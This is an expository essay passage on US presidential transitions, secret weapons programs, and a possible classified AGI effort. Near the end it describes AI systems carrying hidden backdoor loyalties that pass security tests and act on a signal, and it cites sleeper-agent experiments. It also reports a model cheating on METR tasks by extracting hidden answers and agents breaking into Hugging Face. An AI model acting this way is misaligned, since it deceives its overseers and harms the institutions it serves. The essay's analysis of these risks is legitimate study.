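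Ford did face a decision later, over whether to recover the part of the submarine that had fallen back to the seabed. The CIA planned a second mission, codenamed Matador. In September 1974 Kissinger told Ford that the State Department opposed the next step and that he might want to hear the arguments. Ford approved preparations on 6 February 1975. The next day the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Hughes had a contract with the CIA, as Kissinger reminded Ford in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The columnist Jack Anderson and the reporter Seymour Hersh disclosed much more in March, and Ford cancelled the mission in June.

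Ford may have merged the two missions in his memory. The change of president does not seem to have caused the leak that ended the second mission. Bennett (2024), in *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release*, traces the first story to talk among Los Angeles police officers who had been investigating a burglary at a Hughes office on 5 June 1974. A document describing the operation went missing there two months before Nixon resigned.

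### Who decides that somebody has won

After an election, the winner's team cannot get federal money, offices or access to agencies until an official formally recognizes the winner, a finding called ascertainment. The administrator of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, made this finding in every election from 1964 to 2020. The sitting president appoints the administrator, and the original 1963 act did not explain how to tell who had won. This rarely mattered, because losing candidates usually conceded by the next morning.

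The 2000 presidential election depended on a recount in Florida. While the dispute was in court, David Barram, who headed the General Services Administration (GSA) under Bill Clinton, withheld $5.3 million in transition funds and the transition offices in Washington. George W. Bush's running mate, Dick Cheney, ran a privately funded transition from Virginia. According to Baron (2022), a law journal article on how the GSA recognizes a president-elect, Barram recognized Bush only after Al Gore conceded on 13 December, 38 days before the inauguration.

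The delay held back money and access for Bush's transition more than it held back secret information. The CIA had given Bush a four-hour briefing in September, and during the recount it set up an office near his Texas ranch to keep him and his closest advisers informed. In December Clinton spent two hours alone with him and remembered telling him that Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda would be his biggest threat. Bush remembered Clinton mentioning terrorism, but not much about al-Qaeda.

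The 9/11 Commission found in its 2004 report that the dispute over the 2000 election had cut the normal transition period in half and made it harder for the new administration to find, clear and confirm its senior officials. The deputy cabinet officers were not in place until the spring of 2001, and many of the officials below them were not in place until the summer. The Pentagon's undersecretary for policy started work in July.

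The 9/11 Commission did not claim that a longer transition would have prevented the attacks. It wrote that Bush, like earlier presidents, did not have his team on the job until at least six months after he took office. The 36-day recount explains only part of that delay. Richard Clarke, who ran counterterrorism on Clinton's White House staff, kept his job under Bush. In January 2001 he asked for an urgent cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda, but it did not take place until 4 September.

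### November 2020 to January 2021

In 2020 the GSA administrator was Emily Murphy, a Trump appointee. News organizations declared Joe Biden the winner on 7 November, four days after the election, but Donald Trump did not concede and Murphy waited until 23 November to let the formal transition begin. Until then, Baron writes, Biden's team had no access to $7.3 million in federal funds or to the government's institutional support. Its staff could not meet agency officials. Biden did not receive the President's Daily Brief until 30 November because only Trump could approve it and he had not yet done so.

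The trouble continued after ascertainment. On 18 December Axios reported that Christopher Miller, the acting Secretary of Defense, had ordered the Pentagon to stop cooperating with Biden's team. Trump had dismissed Miller's predecessor six days after the election. Miller said both sides had agreed to a holiday pause, but Yohannes Abraham, the transition's executive director, denied this. The timing was poor, because the government had just discovered that Russian hackers had spent months inside the networks of several federal departments.

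On 28 December Biden publicly complained of obstruction at the Pentagon and the White House budget office, and said his team needed a clear picture of the defense budget and the position of American forces around the world. Miller replied that the department had held 164 interviews with more than 400 officials and handed over more than 5,000 pages. Both men may have been right, since a team can receive thousands of pages without getting the ones it asked for. Neither publicly named a weapons program as the subject of the dispute.

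According to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *It's no secret*, which reports on a later edition of Helgerson's book, Trump's intelligence briefings were due to resume on 6 January 2021 after his holiday, but nobody scheduled any more after his supporters attacked the Capitol that day. He therefore received no regular intelligence briefings in the last two weeks of his first term, while he still had sole authority over the nuclear arsenal. On 8 January Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, telephoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask how secure the weapons were. Milley later told the Senate he had explained to her that only the president could order a launch, but that the president did not launch the weapons alone. That afternoon Milley went over the procedures with his staff.

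On 20 January Trump flew to Florida before the ceremony, so one military aide went with him and another stayed near Biden with a second football. Trump's authority ended at noon. Despite the disputed handover, his Deputy Secretary of Defense, David Norquist, who knew the Pentagon's most secret programs, stayed on as acting secretary for two days until the Senate confirmed Biden's choice.

### The handover that people copied

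Bush's staff had planned a very different departure in 2008. The country was fighting two wars and had just entered a financial crisis, and Bush wanted to avoid a repeat of 2001. His national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, had the National Security Council staff write forty classified memoranda for Barack Obama's team. Each described what the administration had found in 2001 on one country or subject, what it had done and what it was leaving unfinished. The staff also wrote more than a dozen contingency plans for crises in the first weeks, such as a North Korean nuclear test or a cyberattack. Hadley and three colleagues published thirty of the memoranda in *Hand-Off* (2023), after the government declassified them.

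On 13 January 2009 the outgoing officials and their successors worked through an imaginary series of bombings in American cities. A week later, members of both teams met in the White House to decide how to respond to intelligence reports that Somali extremists might attack the inauguration. Hillary Clinton, the incoming Secretary of State, asked whether the Secret Service would pull Obama off the podium in front of the whole country if a bomb went off at the back of the crowd. The reports turned out to be false.

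Obama said in November 2016 that Bush's team "could not have been more professional or more gracious", and had let his own people "hit the ground running". Better evidence that he valued the handover is that his staff wrote more than a hundred papers for Trump's team and held a similar exercise on 13 January 2017, which included a pandemic scenario. Congress had by then written such exercises into the transition law. It is harder to tell how closely Obama's staff read Hadley's memoranda, or how closely Trump's staff read the papers from Obama's.

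Two less formal arrangements in 2008 probably mattered more for weapons programs. Obama kept Bush's Secretary of Defense, Robert Gates, so the Pentagon's programs stayed under the same secretary. Bush also reportedly raised Olympic Games with Obama in person instead of relying on a memorandum.

### What the 2022 rule fixed

The *Electoral Count Reform Act* (2022) changed the rule that had stalled Biden's team, which required the GSA administrator to choose a winner before releasing transition resources. If one candidate concedes, the other now qualifies for those resources at once. If more than one candidate has not conceded five days after the election, each gets them.

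Both candidates keep receiving help until the outcome is settled. Government Executive's *The Presidential Transition Law is Getting an Update* (2023) describes three points at which a single candidate can qualify: when that candidate has a majority of pledged electoral votes and no legal or administrative challenge is pending, when the electors vote in December, and when Congress counts the votes on 6 January. While both receive help, the administrator must send Congress weekly updates. In a contested election, both teams could be preparing to govern until two weeks before the inauguration.

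The rule would have shortened Biden's wait in 2020 by about two weeks. It would not have prevented the Pentagon's halt in December, because Murphy had already recognized him by then. It does not require the sitting president to share the President's Daily Brief or add anyone to the access list of a compartmented program. It does not apply when a president dies or resigns.

The law may also create a problem for secrecy. The classified summary goes to the "apparent successful candidate", and during a dispute the law appears to give both contenders that status. Read literally, it could require officials to describe the government's covert operations to someone who turns out to have lost. No election has tested this yet.

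The 2024 transition exposed another gap. Kamala Harris conceded the day after the election, so the winner was not in doubt. But much of the help the law provides depends on agreements that the candidates' teams are supposed to sign before the vote, and Trump's team had not signed them. It signed the White House agreement, due by 1 October, on 26 November, and until then its staff could not go into the agencies or see their internal papers. On 3 December it signed the Justice Department agreement, which let the FBI begin background checks for clearances. It never signed the GSA agreement, which would have provided federal money, offices and secure email but limited private donations.

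Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made up for some of this informally by meeting his replacement, Mike Waltz, who said in November that the two teams were "hand in glove". The clearances took longer to fix. On his first day Trump ordered immediate interim Top Secret clearances, for up to six months, for White House staff whose checks were unfinished. He blamed a backlog left by Biden, though his own team's late signature had delayed the investigators by a month.

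### Did a weapons program ever suffer?

The armed Predator is the strongest candidate for a program slowed by the late handover of 2000–01. In the autumn of 2000 the CIA flew unarmed Predator drones over Afghanistan, and one of them probably filmed bin Laden. The Air Force and the CIA then worked on fitting the drone with a missile. In July 2001 Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, told the agencies to have it ready by 1 September, but it had not flown a combat mission by 11 September. The 9/11 commission gave two main reasons. The missile's warhead, built to destroy tanks, needed changes before it would work against people, and the CIA and the Pentagon had not agreed who would pay for the flights or who would give the order to fire. The recount caused neither problem. Senior officials who arrived in the spring might have settled the dispute between the agencies sooner if they had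 arrived in January, but the commission did not say so.

In February 2025 the Energy Department abruptly dismissed staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds and maintains the country's warheads. News outlets reported up to 350 dismissals, some at the Texas plant that assembles the weapons, while the department said there were fewer than 50. Within days managers were trying to bring most of the staff back, but had trouble reaching some who had lost their government email accounts. Unnamed officials said at the time that the people who ordered the cuts did not seem to know what the agency did.

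These cuts are the closest any of these transitions comes to documented damage, but they are weak evidence that the handover was at fault. Trump had been president for more than three weeks, and his officials could have asked what the agency did before cutting it. A better transition might have told them, but they could also have found out from the agency's website. The public record shows no lasting effect on the warheads.

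The rest of the evidence, including the commission's findings, concerns repeated late clearances, empty offices and missed briefings. Weapons programs continued. Lockheed went on building A-12s after Kennedy's assassination, and the *Glomar Explorer* kept working to raise a sunken Soviet submarine while Nixon's presidency collapsed. A bad handover is more likely to leave a program running without the new president's attention than to stop it.

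That conclusion depends on what has become public. If a delayed briefing had set back a program that is still secret, the papers showing it would be secret too.

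## Does the United States have a classified AGI effort, and who would pass it on?

As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that the US government is building AGI in secret. Private companies build the most capable AI systems. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed the latest ones in *AI #195*: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and two from Google. The government has announced no competing system of its own, but it is an important customer for these models and keeps much of how it uses them secret.

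### Company models on classified networks

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. Los Alamos moved the machine to a classified network that summer. Anthropic said in June 2025 that government agencies were already using special versions of its Claude models in classified settings. By July the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

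These agencies use the models without owning them. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. The company lost a customer but kept the models and could go on improving them.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is the official program that sounds most like a new Manhattan Project. His order compared it to the wartime project in urgency and ambition. Under the order, the Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. Companies supply much of the AI. A column in Townhall, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), puts their promised contribution at $2.4 billion in computing.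 Some of the work will be classified, because the department's laboratories also design warheads. But the stated aim is to speed up science, and the order does not call for building AGI.

### What an outsider cannot rule out

A secret government project to rival the leading AI companies would be hard to hide. Training a frontier model from scratch takes an enormous number of advanced chips, which come from very few suppliers, and as much electricity as a city uses. It also takes experienced researchers, and their colleagues would notice if dozens of them left at once.

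That is a reason for doubt but not proof. Oak Ridge's wartime neighbors could see its plants without knowing what they made, and a data center on a military base would not reveal its purpose either.

Secrecy would be much easier if the government started from a company's finished model. Officials could copy the model's weights and train it further on classified data, with a small staff and a fraction of the computing needed to build a model from scratch. They could do this inside an existing laboratory, as a special access program whose existence the Pentagon does not acknowledge. Outsiders could not tell such a program from the ordinary classified use that agencies already admit to.

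The public has learned of one narrower secret effort. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) has been using AI for months to test encryption standards without sharing the results. Finding flaws in codes is the NSA's traditional work, so this is weak evidence of any wider program.

### Can officials make a company's research secret?

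Under Obama's 2009 order, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. They may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. A company therefore produces classified results when it works under a secret contract, but generally not when it trains a model with its own money.

Congress has never placed AI under secrecy rules like those it made for nuclear weapons. The nuclear category, Restricted Data, can cover a private person's own work, as in the 1979 case against *The Progressive*. It would probably cover a model's instructions for building a hydrogen bomb, but not the model's general ability to reason. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a private invention secret, but only after someone applies for a patent, and AI companies can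 keep their methods private without applying for one. Export controls restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners, but they don't make it secret from Americans.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said in a December 2024 interview that Biden officials had threatened to classify the mathematics behind AI. By his account, they told him that the government had done the same to whole areas of physics during the Cold War. Andreessen had supported Trump in the election, and no public document confirms the conversation. Officials would have needed a new law to classify mathematics that is already public.

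When the law doesn't give officials enough power, they can still ask researchers to cooperate voluntarily. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests. The NSA then persuaded many academic cryptographers to send it their papers before publication.

The NSA seems to have tried something similar in the autumn of 2026. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the *New York Times* account, which relies on unnamed sources. The NSA reportedly asked both companies to pause their research on breaking codes and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The *Financial Times* reported the same request. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it by 4 December.

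On 2 December the NSA told operators of military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to new encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that AI companies had privately alerted the government to unknown weaknesses, and that an official declined to name them. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had informed the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

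The companies also quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same flaws. If the newspapers described the NSA's request correctly, the quotation seems to be a polite objection to it.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes these statements as an effort to calm the public after a week of confusing warnings. The government insisted that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Even so, the arrangement is the nearest thing on record to a secret government AGI program. The companies have discovered something dangerous with a model the public cannot use, and officials have helped decide how much to reveal. But the companies own the model and choose which of their employees may see the findings. As far as the public record shows, they are keeping the findings secret by agreement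 with the government, not under its orders.

### The proposals for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover of AGI development. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect its model weights from Chinese spies, and that no elected government would leave such a powerful weapon to a company's chief executive.

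Aschenbrenner expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, or to work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed do, rather than have soldiers seize their laboratories. He expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He admitted that this would give private companies an unprecedented role in a weapon of mass destruction, since contractors that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a complete one. In a footnote he recalled that even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project. To avoid a repeat, he suggested that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials.

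Aschenbrenner's deadline has two years left. He was right that Washington would become alarmed around 2026, and he named AI systems hacking on their own as a possible trigger. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The government responded by asking the companies to police themselves, and they remain competitors. Aschenbrenner also expected AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2028 or 2029, but he does not discuss the difficulty that Americans would be choosing and installing a new president at about the same time.

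The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, took up the idea in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It called for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and for the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. Congress has not openly funded such a program.

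Around the time the new president took office, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, sent him a memorandum titled *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. It said that the United States had no named national AGI program, while China had at least two institutes openly pursuing AGI. The think tank recommended several projects at once, arguing that AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did and that the country could afford more than one attempt. It proposed that a general, under a presidential AI czar, run a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, and that the National Security Council prepare ways to destroy or delay an enemy's AGI systems.

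Trump appointed an AI czar, the investor David Sacks, but the government has not announced a cluster of the kind the think tank described. It has offered companies land at Energy Department sites for data centers that the companies would own. The sites include Oak Ridge and two from Truman's expansion of the bomb program, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

Schmidt himself soon argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a public race for a decisive advantage would work only if China did not respond, and that a Chinese government that feared permanent inferiority would more likely steal the model weights, sabotage the data centers or threaten to attack them. In 1942 Germany and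 Japan did not know enough about the American bomb project to try any of this.

This objection is strongest against the open program the commission proposed. A secret project might avoid provoking anyone for a while, but the government would need to hide the computing, and discovery would alarm China more than an announcement would. Aschenbrenner answered the threat of theft by arguing that private companies are even easier to steal from, but he said less about sabotage.

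Others oppose government control on principle. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every revolution in communications has brought demands for central management in the name of safety or security, and that proposals to control AI are the latest. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to oligarchs. He reaches a conclusion close to Aschenbrenner's, but out of distrust of the companies' owners rather than fear of China.

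### What Biden left to Trump

Frontier AI policy has passed from one administration to another once, in January 2025. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. On 24 October 2024, he signed a national security memorandum on AI with a classified annex. The memorandum told agencies to adopt frontier models faster and to treat protecting American AI companies from spies as an intelligence priority. It also directed the NSA to develop a way to secretly test models for hacking ability, and the Energy Department to do something similar for nuclear dangers.

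Biden signed the memorandum twelve days before the election. It gave the two agencies 120 days to build those tests, so their deadline fell on 21 February 2025, a month after he left office.

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day. He left the memorandum in place but told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days and recommend which to cancel. Because the classified annex has not been released, the public cannot judge how much of Biden's secret AI policy survived. The idea of classified testing did survive, and Trump's June 2026 order on measuring models' hacking abilities revived part of what Biden had asked for.

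Officials from the Biden and Trump administrations have said little about what they told each other during the transition. In his last days in office, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, publicly warned that AI could bring catastrophe and said the government would need a new kind of relationship with the private companies that held such power. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems would probably arrive during Trump's presidency. Trump's officials described what they inherited mainly as burdensome regulation. Nobody from either administration has publicly mentioned handing over a secret AGI program, but they would be forbidden to mention one, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

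A week before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but two days before the deadline Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. Private AI development continued without a pause. On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Construction had already begun at the first site, in Texas.

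### Who holds the levers now

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. The same day, Trump signed an order telling agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) notes that this does not create a new technical category. A federal paper on "super intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary AI systems such as chatbots.

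Officials and the six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI) met on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and each will aim to have a committee of independent directors meet to review its compliance. The companies choose the auditors and their own boards read the results, so unless that changes, the government may have no complete set of audits to give the next president.

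Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October in a social media post, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. None of the six runs the Energy Department, which has both the Genesis Mission and the nuclear weapons laboratories.

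The Super Intelligence Force has less power than its name suggests. It coordinates other agencies, and a new president could abolish it as easily as Trump created it. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, but Congress created the Space Force as a branch of the military with its own troops. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that the group is not a research laboratory, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator. Its first task is a report, due within 120 days, on the risks of AI and the role the government should play.

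Other officials have more direct power. The Justice Department's own task force is the main contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force coordinates civil and criminal cases involving AI and can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. The NSA has its classified tests, and its reported request to OpenAI and Anthropic shows how far it may be able to go without a legal order.

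Congress could change this. After the midterm elections, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. She said this could not wait until 2027, but it will probably take at least that long, because any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January must be reintroduced.

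The next scheduled handover is on 20 January 2029. If the present arrangement lasts until then, Clayton and most of his colleagues will leave with Trump. Career officials at the NSA and the Energy Department will stay, and so will the companies' executives, who have no duty to brief a president-elect. The president-elect would learn of a dangerous discovery like the one in cryptography before the inauguration if Trump's officials included it in the classified summary that the transition law calls for, or if a company chose to disclose it.

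## How would handing over an AGI effort differ from handing over a bomb program?

The winner of the presidential election on 7 November 2028 will take office 74 days later. The weapons that earlier presidents inherited changed little in that much time. What Eisenhower read about the hydrogen test in November 1952 was still accurate when he took office in January. A secret AGI project could change considerably in the same period. It might also need far fewer people than a bomb program and be much easier to copy.

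### Seventy-four days

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

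If the time horizon doubles every four months, or about 122 days, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 (2^(74/122)) in the 74 days between the election and the inauguration. Over a four-year term, it doubles twelve times and grows by a factor of about 4,000.

METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach 64 weeks by election day, two years later, and about 98 weeks by the inauguration. By the end of the new president's term it would be close to 8,000 years of one person's work, a figure too large to take the extrapolation literally.

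The result depends on the doubling time, and METR has published several estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at 196 days for the period since 2019 but 89 days for the period since 2024.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 74 days | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, trend since 2019 | 1.3 times | about 175 times |
| 4 months | the example above | 1.5 times | about 4,000 times |
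| 3.6 months | November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 1.6 times | about 10,000 times |
| 89 days | METR, trend since 2024 | 1.8 times | about 87,000 times |

The growth during a transition is modest in every row, and smaller than the error in measuring a single model. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. Two recent products give a better idea of what 74 days can bring. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and launched GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on long professional assignments in OpenAI's own tests, at less than a third of the cost. A president-elect who had studied the first model would have found the second familiar, but the same budget would have bought more than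 three times as much work.

Growth over a whole term is the more serious problem. Johnson left the 1964 predelegation instructions unchanged for four years, and Nixon did not order smaller nuclear options until five years after his first briefing. At four months per doubling, five years is fifteen doublings. Rules that a new president approved in January 2029 would soon govern a system that nobody had in mind when writing them.

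### What the doublings leave out

A model with a longer time horizon is not proportionally more capable. Chris McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, extends the four-month trend to 2028 and concludes that the best models will then be "250 times more capable" than today's. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows why that conclusion is unreliable. It recalculates METR's results without assuming that each multiple of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

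METR also has few long tasks to measure with. Its January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Cheating also complicates the measurements. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes extracted hidden answers instead of doing the work, and METR found that the time horizon depended heavily on how it counted those attempts.

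Tasks in such a suite need checkable answers. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A president would want an AGI's advice mostly on questions whose answers are hard to check, such as whether a rival is bluffing.

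Estimates based on the companies' own figures are lower too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated the length of real research task that OpenAI's and Google's models finish 80 percent of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, while an extrapolation of METR's chart implies several hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. The gap between real and benchmark tasks would matter less if both grew at the same rate, since a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings.

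OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers some support to both sides. Its agents' estimated success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. That is fast progress, but the agents are far from reliably finishing a week's work, and OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

The trend could also speed up. Four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic have a central estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that AI's growing use in research could account for about 80 percent of the speedup, though other analysts attribute more of it to higher spending. If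 AI keeps accelerating its own development, assuming a steady doubling will underestimate progress. Companies or governments might also slow development deliberately, as Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and then every row of the table would be too high.

### Fewer people who can refuse

A bomb program needs many people, from the workers at plants like Oak Ridge to the aircrews who drop the bombs. Any of them could in principle check the program by refusing to take part or by talking, but few did in wartime. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the work went on without him. Klaus Fuchs leaked secrets, but to Moscow. The check worked better in 1968, when press rumors led Johnson to stop nuclear planning for Khe Sanh.

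*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this check. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. If AI systems could do those jobs better than people, a leader would no longer need anyone's consent. The argument concerns systems far more capable than today's, which would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

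In the simplest version, a leader openly replaces staff with AI that obeys him. Forethought describes a hypothetical country under threat that rushes to buy robot soldiers. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

A hidden loyalty in an AI system is harder to catch. The chief executive of an AI company could replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would train its successors the same way. The armed forces could eventually buy these systems, which would pass every security test and then act on his signal. Forethought notes that historical coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way, so he would not need the whole army.

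A small group could also keep the best system for itself and use it to develop weapons without human engineers who might talk, to hack other forces' robots, or to find weak points in a constitution. Secrecy rules would make this easier. The Manhattan Project limited who had access to its secrets, but the few people at the top still needed thousands of others to build anything. In an AGI project, the people with access could put millions of copies of the system to work without anyone else's help.

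The best evidence that hidden loyalties are possible comes from laboratory experiments. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write sound code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. But the researchers planted only one simple trigger, and nobody has shown that a loyalty to one person could survive several generations of models and guide a complicated plot. Forethought also acknowledges that the first two dangers depend on governments or armies deploying such systems. It expects the military to be cautious but fears that competition with a rival would override that caution.

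### Presidential control of the executive branch

A president might gain some of this power lawfully. Under the theory of the unitary executive, which the Supreme Court increasingly favors, the president must control everything the executive branch does. In practice, no president could supervise nearly three million employees. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, recalls Truman's prediction that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders, "And nothing will happen." Rozenshtein argues that AI could make the theory practical for the first time.

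Rozenshtein suggests that officials could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to screen every memorandum and recommendation in the government. The president would in effect have an opinion on thousands of questions he had never considered. Early in 2025, Rozenshtein says, the Trump administration used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to an email about their future. Officials could use the same method to look for dissent. He thinks existing law would permit most of this and that none of it requires AGI.

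He describes four other ways in which AI could extend a president's reach. It could create a permanent state of emergency, because adversaries would have AI too. It could also allow the government to enforce every law against everyone, flood the public with official messages, and hide military decisions inside systems that nobody can explain. In one of his scenarios, an American system detects an intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and attacks the foreign military behind it within three minutes, using authority that officials delegated beforehand. The president learns of the attack at breakfast. Eisenhower also gave his generals instructions in advance, but they covered only a major attack.

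Rozenshtein sees bureaucratic friction as a protection against tyranny, but the nuclear record gives some support to the view that friction can also undermine legitimate presidential control. With better tools for supervision, Carter and Reagan might have noticed that the planners in Omaha were not using their guidance. An AI system that told a new president which orders the agencies had ignored would be useful, but hard to limit to good purposes. One of Rozenshtein's proposed remedies is for Congress to regulate AI inside the executive branch. Courts could read the Constitution to allow this, but the legal argument is untested, and he is more confident of his diagnosis than of any remedy.

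### Copies and owners

Truman inherited factories, a stock of uranium and plutonium, and the people who knew how to use them. Nobody could have carried off a plant like Hanford, but an AGI's weights are a file, so a departing official or engineer could keep a copy without leaving a gap in any inventory. A hidden drive holding that copy would be much harder to find than the toxin in the CIA's vault.

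Foreign spies could also take a copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites research on how Soviet spying defeated the Manhattan Project's security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that key ideas would leak from an AI project even with protection as strict as that at Los Alamos. The Soviets still had to build reactors and separate plutonium after they stole the bomb design, whereas a thief with an AGI's weights would have a finished system.

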